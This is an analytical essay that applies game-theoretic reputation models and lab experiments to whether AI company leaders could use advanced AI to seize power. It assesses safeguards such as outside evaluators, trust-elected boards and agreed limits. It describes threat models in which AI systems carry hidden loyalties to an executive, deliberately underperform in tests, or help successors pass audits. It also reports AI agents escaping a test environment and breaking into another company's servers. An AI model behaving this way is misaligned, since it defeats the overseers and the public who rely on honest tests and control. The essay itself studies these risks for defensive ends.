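In the reputation model, trust should collapse once everyone knows that a player is an opportunist. Cox and colleagues tested this with 264 students at Ohio State University, using the alternating prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Each student played five ten-round games against different opponents, without knowing that anyone would later see their record. They then played five more against new opponents. In half of the sessions, both players in these later games could see each other's record from the first five. In the rest, only the second mover could see the first mover's record.

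First movers who could see the second movers' records cooperated in 61 per cent of rounds, compared with 53 per cent for those who could not. The increase is only weakly significant. But if reputation had been sustaining cooperation, showing the records should have reduced it, because many second movers had already betrayed a cooperating partner.

Most of the second movers whose records exposed them as opportunists did not give up on cooperation either. Of the 38 who had either refused to cooperate at first or cooperated and then stopped, only 10 mostly refused from the start in the later games. First movers who had been trusting became more cautious with partners who had usually refused from the start. First movers who had been wary became, if anything, slightly more trusting.

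Cox and colleagues explain this with "naïve" beliefs. Each player guesses when the other will start defecting and plans around that guess, without considering what the other expects. A player who thinks defection is equally likely in every round will do best by cooperating until the second-to-last round. If a partner's record shows that they usually cooperate until round eight, for example, it proves that they are an opportunist, but it still reassures a wary player who expected defection sooner. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that fairness may also have played a part.

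An experiment by John Kagel and Peter McGee shows people's thinking more directly, because teams of two discussed each move by text before making it. According to Cox and colleagues, the teams tried to defect one round before their opponents would, but did not consider that their opponents might be doing the same. The discussions contained no sign of anyone trying to pass as an irrational cooperator. This is probably the strongest evidence against the 1982 model as a description of people's reasoning. It is weaker evidence against the model's predictions, because a team that delays defecting while cooperation still benefits it behaves much like one protecting its reputation.

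An experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens, also described by Cox and colleagues, may provide the most useful measurement for the question about leaders. Participants played an alternating prisoner's dilemma with an uncertain end, and could choose one action in case the current round was the last and another in case the game went on. Among second movers who returned cooperation, between a third and two-thirds did so only if the game would continue. Before the last round, their behavior would not have distinguished them from those who returned cooperation even at the end.

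### From the laboratory to a powerful individual

Many people who will betray a partner at the end cooperate while they still have future dealings to protect, and their partners cooperate with them even when they half expect the betrayal. Some people cooperate to the end. This pattern appears in so many versions of these games that it probably holds outside them too. The experiments also suggest that people don't withdraw their trust as early or as completely as the equilibrium predicts, since lenders sometimes lent after a default and first movers trusted partners with poor records.

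The share of faithful people is much harder to carry over to leaders near a decisive AI moment, because keeping faith cost participants so little. In Mao and colleagues' study, defecting against a cooperating partner earned an extra two points, worth about one cent. In Cox and colleagues' study it was worth about 25 cents on average (original calculations from the payment rules and average earnings). It is encouraging that 40 per cent of people will repeatedly turn down a cent, but this is weak evidence of how many would turn down permanent control over other people.

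The evidence on larger amounts is limited. Cox and colleagues mention an experiment by Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton in which second movers returned cooperation less often as the temptation to defect grew. Raising all the payoffs together made second movers slightly more cooperative in Britain and less cooperative in the United States. Even with small laboratory sums, Andreoni and Samuelson found that players cooperated less in the last round when it carried more of the stakes. So the gain from betraying someone, compared with the gain from cooperating, appears to matter more than the overall size of the sums.

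The participants were mostly students or people doing small jobs online, and they were anonymous. Betraying a partner couldn't damage their reputation outside the study, so they had less outside reason to cooperate than a public figure would. But none of them had competed for years to reach a position of power. That competition may favour people who are good at appearing trustworthy, though these experiments can't show whether it does. If it does, the share of principled people among leaders could be well below the share among students.

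Players did most of the learning described above by replaying the whole game, but a leader may reach a decisive moment only once. First games are therefore a better guide than later ones. Across the studies that Embrey and colleagues analysed, including their own, between 10 and 37 per cent of people cooperated in the last round of their first game. That rate usually fell with practice, so some of this cooperation was probably due to inexperience. A leader with capable advisers may not need that practice, and Kagel and McGee's two-person teams cooperated less than individuals at first.

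A leader may also not know which round is the last. Experiments have given mixed results on whether this uncertainty sustains cooperation. In a study by Lisa Bruttel, Werner Güth and Ulrich Kamecke, cooperation lasted closer to the end when players were unsure of the number of rounds. Many kept cooperating even after learning privately how many rounds were left. Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace found no significant difference in cooperation between games with known, random and unspecified endings.

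The greatest difference is what happens after the last round. In the laboratory, players collect their money and leave. A player who defects at the end cannot use the winnings to change the rules or stop others from leaving, and the betrayed player has lost very little. None of these experiments reproduces Case B, where a leader with a clean record gains power that nobody can refuse.

These experiments bear on Case A, where a last truster who is slightly too generous gives opportunists a reason to wait. In the second half of Embrey and colleagues' sessions, after at least 15 games of practice, 3 or 4 per cent of players still cooperated in the last round. People would surely take more care when a mistake could ruin them, but in Case A it would be too generous to trust a leader in the last round more than about one time in a thousand.

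## Do the model's premises hold for AI leaders?

To apply the trust game to AI, let the leader be the head of a company that builds the most advanced AI systems. Several groups play the truster's part:

| Who relies on the leader | What relying means | How they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Building what the leader asks for | Resign, strike or speak out |
| The board | Leaving the leader in charge | Dismiss the leader |
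| Investors | Paying for chips and data centres | Withhold money |
| Governments | Buying the company's AI and letting it operate | Regulate the company or take it over |
| The public | Using the AI and accepting the company's influence | Stop using it, protest or vote |

Betrayal means using advanced AI to take or keep power without the consent of the people affected. A round is any decision about whether to give the leader more money, authority or freedom from supervision. The last round is the decisive moment, after which the leader's payoff no longer depends on anyone's trust.

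No published work appears to apply the reputation models to the heads of AI companies in this way. Game theory about AI mostly deals with races. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China and finds that repeating their game makes the competition worse. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* concerns rivals who each decide whether to build a superintelligent AI. Neither paper includes anyone deciding whether to trust a leader, so the application below is original, though sources supply parts of the argument.

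### Does the leader act on self-interest?

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar suggest that many people would seize power only if they found themselves with an easy chance, which is close to the models' opportunist. In Filan's interview *46 – Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, including coups by heads of state, but called the figure "very made up". He thinks company heads will quite probably want somewhat more power, but is less sure that one would take an egregious step to get it, or that the step would work.

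An opportunist in this sense need not be greedy, since someone who sincerely believes that a rival would misuse absolute power may think it right to take that power first. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the Forethought report, one contributor accepts that fear can have this effect but points out that only one person or small group can win, so each leader is better off joining the rest to prevent any seizure of power. This argument is good while several companies are level, but much weaker for the head of a company that is far ahead, who may no longer think their odds of winning are poor.

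Self-interest could also restrain a leader in the last round, which the earlier models left out. Anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI, and can't easily ask people to supervise it because most people would oppose the plan. Let q be the probability that the AI is disloyal, W what the leader gains if it stays loyal, and D what the leader loses if it doesn't. The attempt's expected value is (1 − q)W − qD, which is positive only if q is below W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, a 10 per cent risk is enough to deter the leader. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has the same threshold for a different choice, whether to build superintelligent AI when the other side holds back.

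Filan suggested that even a 5 per cent risk should deter someone with a comfortable life. Davidson was not convinced, because a leader who already considers an AI safe enough to release has accepted most of that risk, and training it to be loyal may add little more. But Davidson agreed that a plotter would want to spread the company's AI through the armed forces faster than its rivals could spread theirs, and that a leader who feared losing control of the AI would hesitate to do that.

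### Do others think some leaders are principled?

The company heads' statements are one source of such a belief. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that voluntary action will not be enough and that governments will have to bind everyone to some extent. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"* is much more critical of what the heads of AI companies write, and doubts that it honestly describes their opinions. By Bayes' rule, a statement raises p only if an opportunist would have been less likely than a principled leader to make it, and most statements are easy to make.

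A tiny prior that a player is principled can support trust when the stakes are modest, but when every round could be ruinous, it does so only if hundreds of rounds remain. If AI advances quickly, there may not be that many decisions left about whether to trust a leader.

People also need to know what the leader is principled about. A leader might be firmly committed to preventing a catastrophe, or to keeping a hostile government from getting decisive AI first, but not particularly committed to obeying a board. Such a leader could keep every promise for years and then break one with a clear conscience because the goal seemed to require it, which makes them as dangerous to the last truster as an opportunist.

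### Can others see what the leader does?

AI companies are still staffed largely by people who talk to friends and former colleagues, and Davidson expects that a company that asked its staff to keep a coup quiet would fail. A plotter would also leave evidence in the AI itself. If a company trained a model to be secretly loyal to its chief executive, someone might examine a stored copy five years later with better tests. In the discussion of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario, one contributor doubts that anyone could shift the balance of power very far without the losers noticing.

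Much of this protection depends on people doing the research. Once AI systems do it, a leader could change those systems with few human witnesses. Forethought noted in 2025 that companies had no duty to publish what their internal models could do, and warned that a loyal model might deliberately do badly in tests so that outsiders would underestimate it.

In the models, a betrayal becomes known in the round in which it happens. That assumption fails if a leader prepares in secret, because the leader faces no penalty until someone finds out. Staff and governments might see many promises kept while the leader was already preparing the one betrayal that mattered. A clean record is therefore evidence only about conduct that others had a real chance of seeing.

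### How people have refused until now

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where officers who had taken power in a coup eventually handed it back to a more democratic government. They could give orders, but the country ran badly without the rest of society's willing cooperation. Large projects have needed cooperation too. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that organisers of projects this large have had to convince their workers that the work is at least acceptable.

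Refusal has never been fully reliable, because it depends on what people expect of each other. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as attempts to change those expectations. Most soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have already won. Or they gather the generals, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anybody objects. A tenth of an army can win this way against a majority that would have stopped the coup if its members had known each other's views.

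A board or a workforce could fail in the same way, because each member might be willing to oppose the leader with the others but afraid to do so alone. The last truster in the trust game is a single person, whereas here many people have to decide together, perhaps within hours.

### How AI could take that power away

Forethought argues that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a seizure of power has always needed. This replacement might start as ordinary automation. In one of the report's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with AI that carries out any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to follow ethical rules as well, but managers say this would slow the work. Building a hidden loyalty into the next model may not be illegal, so the AI would do it if asked, whereas an engineer might have refused or told someone.

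The leader could then have these systems make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation could do the same to its successor. Armies and government departments might eventually buy the company's AI, or robots and drones designed by it. They would test these systems, but the systems might have had expert help in passing. Davidson thinks it could be enough if a tenth of the systems obeyed the leader and the rest did nothing in the confusion.

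All of this is easier for someone with exclusive access to the most capable AI. If AI systems can improve themselves, the first company to reach that point might leave its rivals far behind, and auditors with weaker AI might be unable to find what it had hidden. The company's head would have the best political advice and the strongest hacking tools, and might be able to develop weapons without employing anyone who could raise the alarm. After a coup, AI workers could make strikes useless, and the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped.

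These changes would move a leader from Case A, where people can still refuse in the last round, towards Case B, where they cannot. Replacing staff with obedient AI visibly removes one group's power to refuse. A secret loyalty raises f, the probability that a refusal fails, but nobody finds out until they try to refuse. With a prize of 1,000, every opportunist waited when f was above one in a thousand.

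Several separate checks can together reach one in a thousand, even though that sounds very demanding. Suppose three bodies could each stop a leader, and each would fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If all three rely on the same company's AI and it is secretly loyal, they may fail together nearly one time in ten (an original calculation). So it matters a lot whether one company ends up supplying everyone, which Forethought also warns about.

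### What a leader still depends on

When Forethought published its report in April 2025, AI systems were far from able to do these things, and hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would have been very difficult. Davidson also sees obstacles that apply more to company heads than to heads of state. A president can openly demand that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, but a company head has no such authority and would have to hide the loyalty from customers and staff. A modern army would also run hundreds of different AI systems on different equipment, with military security staff looking for sabotage, so controlling them all through one hidden loyalty may be too hard.

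AI companies also need a lot of hardware. Forethought cites estimates that data centres could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so a leader depends on investors, chip makers and power companies. Nobody can hide a site of that size or move it quickly, and a government could cut off its electricity or send in the police. This is a strong check as long as the people who would order and carry out such a shutdown don't depend on the company's own AI.

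Staff may be a stronger check than their record suggests. Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that the people who build AI have barely begun to use their power, and describes a scenario in which they press for a seat on the company's board. They would have to use that power early, though, because it lasts only while the company needs them.

Rival companies could keep refusal effective for longer. Davidson points out that two companies with separately trained systems could check each other's models for secret loyalties. One company's AI could control a military robot while the other's could switch the robot off. These checks require at least two companies of similar strength, and experts disagree about whether there will be. In a survey of 350 foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, 46 per cent expected only a few actors to be able to develop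 the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54 per cent expected dozens of states and other actors to have that ability. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal attribute the split to disagreement about whether advanced AI will stay expensive to build.

The state's ability to use force backs all these checks. Private firms have long made weapons, and Davidson knows of none that used them to stage a coup. They would have needed soldiers, whom the armed forces train, and the help of competing suppliers. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company would not need other suppliers' help. Until then, a government can overpower any company. It could also nationalise one. According to Futurism, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it might be better if building human-level AI were a government project, though that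 did not seem very likely on the current course. Nationalisation would restrain the company head, but whoever ran the government's project would pose the same problem, and Forethought considers a single central project more dangerous than several competing ones.

Only 5 per cent of the experts in the survey expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep pace with AI, and 75 per cent expected non-state actors to gain leverage over the state. These answers are evidence of a trend, but they don't show that companies could defy a government by force.

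On this evidence, the heads of AI companies are currently nearer to Case A, because none of them could take over a country without help from people who are free to refuse. Their situation is moving towards Case B, though. A company's own staff may be the first to lose their power to refuse, because AI can replace them before it can replace an army.

### When refusing costs too much

People can also lose the power to refuse a leader without any hidden technology, if they come to believe that refusing would be worse. A common argument for building AI quickly is that someone else will build it anyway, and that this would be more dangerous. Anyone who believes that has a reason not to refuse, because refusing would help a rival they trust even less.

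Trusters will accept a less reliable leader if refusing also harms them. In the last round of Case A, with 1 to gain, 99 to lose and no loss from refusing, they need to be 99 per cent sure that the leader will honour their trust. If refusing leaves them c worse off, because a worse leader may then win, they will trust this leader when the probability of being honoured is at least (99 − c)/100. With c = 50, the threshold is 49 per cent (an original calculation), so they would risk everything on a leader who is more likely than not to betray them, even though they are free to refuse.

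An opportunist therefore gains if people fear the alternatives, whether or not the fear is justified. This fear also helps explain why people might let Case B come about when they could still prevent it. A board that dismissed its chief executive might get a similar one, and a government that closed one company might strengthen another abroad.

### Will everyone know when the end is near, and is it really the end?

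The leader is likely to know more about timing than anyone else. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has argued that the higher the risk of catastrophe, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. That requires people to see the danger in time. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, more than 70 per cent of the experts thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. A leader with private access to the best systems could recognise the decisive moment months before the public did. In the equal-stakes trust game with p = 0.05, people who believe that ten rounds remain will trust the leader without hesitation, but if the leader knows that this round is the last, the chance of betrayal is 95 per cent.

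The models also assume that nothing after the last round depends on reputation. Forethought's worst case fits this assumption well, since a ruler with a loyal AI workforce would need no allies and might stay in power indefinitely. But Hadshar points out that someone who took over one institution could still be far from making all the important decisions about the future, because no single institution makes them all today. Someone who had seized one country might still need other governments to trade with it or keep the peace, and those governments would have just learned whether that person could be trusted. The seizure would then be a very large round but not the last one, so some of the restraint of Case A would remain. A leader may also care how history will judge them, though someone who controlled what people read could hope to influence that too.

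### Three readings of the same situation

The first reading is that reputation restrains leaders for most of the period, which makes attempts unlikely and early ones self-defeating. Davidson holds part of this view, without mentioning the reputation models. Davidson says that for most of the time that AI is rapidly improving, a plotter's analysis might be that "you might get caught".

Another original calculation partly supports this reading. Suppose an opportunist has 20 ordinary rounds left, worth 1 each, followed by a moment when an attempt to seize power would have a 90 per cent chance of success and bring 1,000. Waiting is worth 20 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 920. If a failed attempt leaves the opportunist with nothing, trying now makes sense only if the chance of success is above 92 per cent, so early attempts should be very rare.

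But ordinary dealings account for only 20 of the 920. A leader who expected no better opportunity later would try now at any chance of success above 2 per cent. If failure also meant punishment as bad as success is good (−1,000), that threshold would rise to 51 per cent. So the restraint comes mostly from fear of punishment and hope of a better moment, and a good reputation matters mainly because it keeps the leader in place until then. Competition weakens the restraint. If a rival has an even chance of seizing power first, waiting is worth at most 20 + 450 = 470, and an early attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success above 47 per cent.

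The second reading of the same numbers is that people learn least from good conduct when it matters most, because opportunists waiting for a better moment behave just as principled leaders do. Forethought comes close to this view when it says that leaders might consider seizing power only if they had a clear opportunity. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* assumes such a person in its story and leaves readers to decide how doubtful that assumption is. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"* reaches a similar practical conclusion for a different reason, arguing that a plan that fails if one company head says no "is no plan at all". None of these works derives its view from a model of reputation.

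The third reading is that the models do not apply, for example because leaders act from conviction. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep going at full speed for much longer. If leaders of these companies really fear a catastrophe, that fear may explain more of what they do than concern for their reputation does. The models can include such people as committed types, but cannot determine what they are committed to. Someone with strong convictions might either give up power or seize it to avoid a disaster.

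In the other version, there is essentially no repeated game. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that most global problems become easier to manage as the parties deal with each other repeatedly and the damage becomes visible, but that with human-level AI these conditions are absent or come too slowly. The argument is persuasive for the decisive moment, which may come only once, but less so for the years before it, when company heads have to go back to the same investors, employees and governments many times. Together, the two periods match Case B, in which a long series of ordinary dealings is followed by one move outside the series.

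Each reading leads one to expect something different before the decisive moment (these predictions are original):

| Reading | What one would expect to see beforehand |
|---|---|
| Reputation restrains leaders | Leaders behave better where others can see and punish a lapse; while refusal is reliable, some opportunists betray trust for small gains as the end approaches |
| Good conduct stops being informative | Nearly all records stay clean, while opportunists quietly weaken other people's ability to check or refuse them |
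| Leaders act from conviction | Conduct changes little with who is watching; leaders accept losses that nobody rewards, or break faith openly and give their reasons |
| There is no repeated game | Lapses cost leaders little, and a good record does not help them to get money or authority |

Clean records across the industry would do little to settle which reading is right. They fit the second, but they would also appear under the first if the end were still far off or if most leaders were principled. A few exposed betrayals for modest gains would reflect badly on the people involved, but would be mildly reassuring about everyone's power to refuse, since opportunists give up the final prize only when they don't expect to get it.

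Leaders probably reveal most about their intentions by how they treat other people's power to refuse them, especially when they could weaken it without anyone noticing soon. An opportunist waiting for the last round needs other people's refusals to fail in that round, and so loses much more by strengthening their power to refuse than a leader who intends to keep their word. This evidence can still mislead, because an opportunist may gladly support checks that bind only rivals, and a leader with strong convictions may remove checks they sincerely believe are dangerous.

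## What leaders' conduct reveals, and which safeguards change the last round

How a leader treats other people's power to refuse is one kind of evidence, and Bayes' rule gives a test that works for every kind. How much likelier is this act from a principled leader than from an opportunist who wants to look like one? Suppose p is 5 per cent, and 90 per cent of principled leaders would do a certain thing in a certain situation. If 80 per cent of opportunists would do it too, seeing a leader do it raises p only to 5.6 per cent. If only 10 per cent of opportunists would, p rises to 32 per cent. These figures and the rest of the table are original calculations:

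| Chance that a principled leader would do it | Chance that an opportunist would | p afterwards, starting from 5% | Such acts needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 5.6% | 65 |
| 90% | 45% | 9.5% | 11 |
| 90% | 10% | 32% | 4 |
| 90% | 1% | 83% | 2 |
| 45% | 90% | 2.6% | Never |

The last truster in Case A needs p to be 99 per cent. The last column gives repeated acts too much weight, because it treats each one as independent evidence. An opportunist who will publish one essay about safety will probably publish ten, so the other nine add little evidence.

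An act distinguishes a principled leader from an opportunist only if the opportunist would lose more by doing it. "Principled" here means only that the leader would not use AI to seize power. Most of what AI companies did in 2026 concerned accidents and misuse, and a leader could be very careful about those and still want power. Boards, lawyers and staff also shape a company's decisions, so those decisions are weaker evidence about the company's leader than personal choices would be.

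### A promise withdrawn

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new version dropped the pledge to pause, and that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company would no longer be "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not act on a later change of mind, which is a good description of a committed type.

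Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It could have made the later requirements easy to meet, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy. It now separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes goals, grades its own progress on them, and issues risk reports every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances.

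A principled leader who concludes that a promise will be impossible to keep has good reason to withdraw it openly before it falls due. An opportunist who expects the promise to become burdensome also has a reason to withdraw it. But Anthropic made the change before reaching the levels where it expected trouble, so an opportunist who cared mostly about appearances could have left the wording alone for the time being. Because these considerations conflict, the decision probably should not move p much either way.

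People should give less weight to voluntary promises, whoever makes them, because a company that can rewrite its policy is not bound by it. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, people also disagree about whether such policies had ever promised a pause if competitors carried on. One contributor concedes that an early description was not explicit about this, but thinks it would be odd to read in an exception for that case. If people cannot agree on what a leader promised, the leader can depart from it without causing the loss of trust that the model relies on.

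In November, critics cited the decision in a public statement against Anthropic. The policy had been public for nine months, so the statement added little evidence about the company's leaders. It could still affect the leaders, because it showed each critic how many others agreed.

### Three dismissals

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. By October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety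 concerns or speaking out". Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told he had been fired for how he did it. Balesni, who had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their letter said that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

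A principled leader would dismiss people who mishandled secrets, because leaks from an AI company could help thieves or hostile states. An opportunist would do the same, and might also dismiss people whose only fault was telling outsiders too much, so such dismissals are at least as likely under an opportunist. How much more likely depends on how often real breaches happen, and outsiders cannot see what the three researchers shared. Like the mechanic's later customers, they know that a car got a new engine but not whether it needed one. Both accounts could be sincere if the two sides understood the same policy differently. Without more facts, outsiders should change p very little.

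The three researchers feared that what OpenAI had said about their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to speak. If that happens, outsiders lose one of their best sources of information, whatever anyone's motives were. But the researchers were able to put their own case to the public quickly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), their open letter appeared on 8 October, a week after the first news report.

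People at both companies had been speaking openly a month earlier. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, publicly supported Coxon but added that the company was trying its best. In the same week, OpenAI's chief scientist published doubts about continuing at full speed. Tolerating open dissent from senior staff is some evidence of leaders' good faith, but an opportunist who had not yet started to prepare anything would also have little reason to silence dissenters.

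### Calling for rules

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing AI development in three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies and governments in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlined legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build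 the most powerful AI first.

Someone afraid of a catastrophe would write these essays, but almost any leader could also have a selfish reason to ask for rules. A company in front gains if rules hold everyone in place, and a company behind gains if they hold back the one in front. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race that its head wanted to slow. He allows that the concern may be genuine, and objects mainly to letting the industry police itself.

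Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made their own proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and explains that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title as the proposal, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

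That judgement of the idea seems too harsh, but an opportunist gives up almost nothing by making a proposal that binds nobody until others agree. By the likelihood test, the proposal belongs near the top of the table, with Amodei's essays. It may be most useful as evidence later, if the companies settle on a definite limit, because people will then know what counts as breaking it.

A company's response to a particular law can reveal more than its general views. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Axios also reports OpenAI's reply that it is working on safeguards governments have not yet required, including a policy of publicly reporting serious incidents. A leader can honestly want audits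 and still oppose a badly drafted bill, so to judge the company's sincerity, people would need to know which provisions it fought and what it offered instead.

### Acts that cost something

Besides publishing essays, Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build better ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, but said that even a short wait would stop a new model from starting on its successor at once, and that the company might extend the 14 days.

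It is hard to judge how much these steps are likely to harm Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's filing for its stock market debut, describes a business plan centred on having AI improve AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Any delay to that work would therefore affect something the company values highly. But the shares were up about 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement, which does not suggest that investors expected great harm, though other news may have moved the price.

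Delay is also an imperfect signal because both types dislike it. An opportunist loses some chance of reaching decisive power first, but a principled leader who fears what a rival would do with that power may mind the delay just as much. If so, the six-week delay shows that Anthropic takes accidents seriously but reveals less about whether its leaders would misuse power.

Letting in evaluators is a better way to distinguish principled leaders from opportunists. Suppose an opportunist hopes for a prize of 1,000, and evaluators with real access would have a 10 per cent chance of uncovering the preparations. Admitting them then reduces the opportunist's expected prize by 100 (an original calculation), while a principled leader risks only some leaks, delays and embarrassing reports. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators in September without waiting for others, and Amodei reports that they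 have since begun work.

That is probably the most informative of the acts described here, but evaluators can still miss an opportunist. Opportunists who have prepared nothing yet have nothing for evaluators to find, and they can end a voluntary arrangement before they begin preparing. Evaluators looking for dangerous accidents also may not check whether an AI is secretly loyal to the chief executive.

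### What a safeguard can change

A rule binds an opportunist whether or not the person who proposed it was sincere. A proposal can therefore be weak evidence about a leader and still be an excellent safeguard. The trust game has four places where a safeguard could act:

| What changes | Effect in the model | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Others' power to refuse | A lower f, the chance that a refusal fails | A trust that elects directors; legal power to block training |
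| The cost of refusing | A lower c, so people need not settle for a doubtful leader | Limits that all companies accept |
| What others know | A more accurate p before the last round | Outside tests, evaluators, audits for secret loyalties |
| The size of the last step | A smaller loss L from any one betrayal, or more rounds | A wait before a new model helps build the next |

### Who can say no

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, set out who would control the company after it went public. Anthropic has five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, while the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's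 IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

On paper, the trust can choose directors who will refuse the chief executive. But by Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them, and the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. Suppose the trust would fail to act against a bad leader one time in ten, and the founders and employees would reverse its decision half of the times it did act. The safeguard would then fail 55 per cent of the time (an original calculation). If the employees sided with the founders only one time in 20, it would fail about 15 per cent of the time. So this safeguard depends a good deal on the employees, whose own power to refuse may not last.

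Public investors get almost no say. As Popular AI notes, this may protect long-term research from people who want quicker profits. That helps if profit is what would push a principled leader into bad decisions, but it also makes everyone else more dependent on the founders being principled. Investors can still refuse to provide more money. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion, enough to ignore them for some time. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it could hardly pay without continued income or new funds.

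A government with the legal power to block a training run, as in Amodei's outline, could stop a company from outside before a dangerous model existed, when the company's AI would be less able to help anyone resist. But a president who wanted control of AI might use this power to cripple companies that would not cooperate. To guard against this, Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, buying military AI from several suppliers, and letting no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

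Forethought also recommends that companies train the AI systems that do their research to refuse any request to insert a secret loyalty or bypass security. These refusals would replace the ones engineers might have made before their work was automated. Since the chief executive could order a different version of the AI, Forethought wants security strong enough to keep even senior executives away from models without these restraints.

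### Making refusal cheaper

People may not dare to refuse a leader if they fear a rival more. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expressed that fear in September, according to Axios: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In Case A, the trust threshold fell to 49 per cent when people lost 50 by refusing. If an agreement with rivals cut that loss to 10, the threshold would rise to 89 per cent (an original calculation).

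Agreed limits look more useful as a safeguard than as evidence about leaders. Altman and Brockman's proposal and the second and third steps of Amodei's plan would reduce what a country or a board loses by stopping one company, because the others would have to stay within the same limits. The benefit depends on being able to check that they do. If a rival were secretly breaking the agreement, people who trusted it would lose more by refusing than they realized.

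### Information in time to act on it

Outside evaluators already publish findings that a company's rivals and regulators can use. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, which found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Amodei compares evaluators who work inside an AI company to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Such evaluators would see how the company trains its models as well as the finished product.

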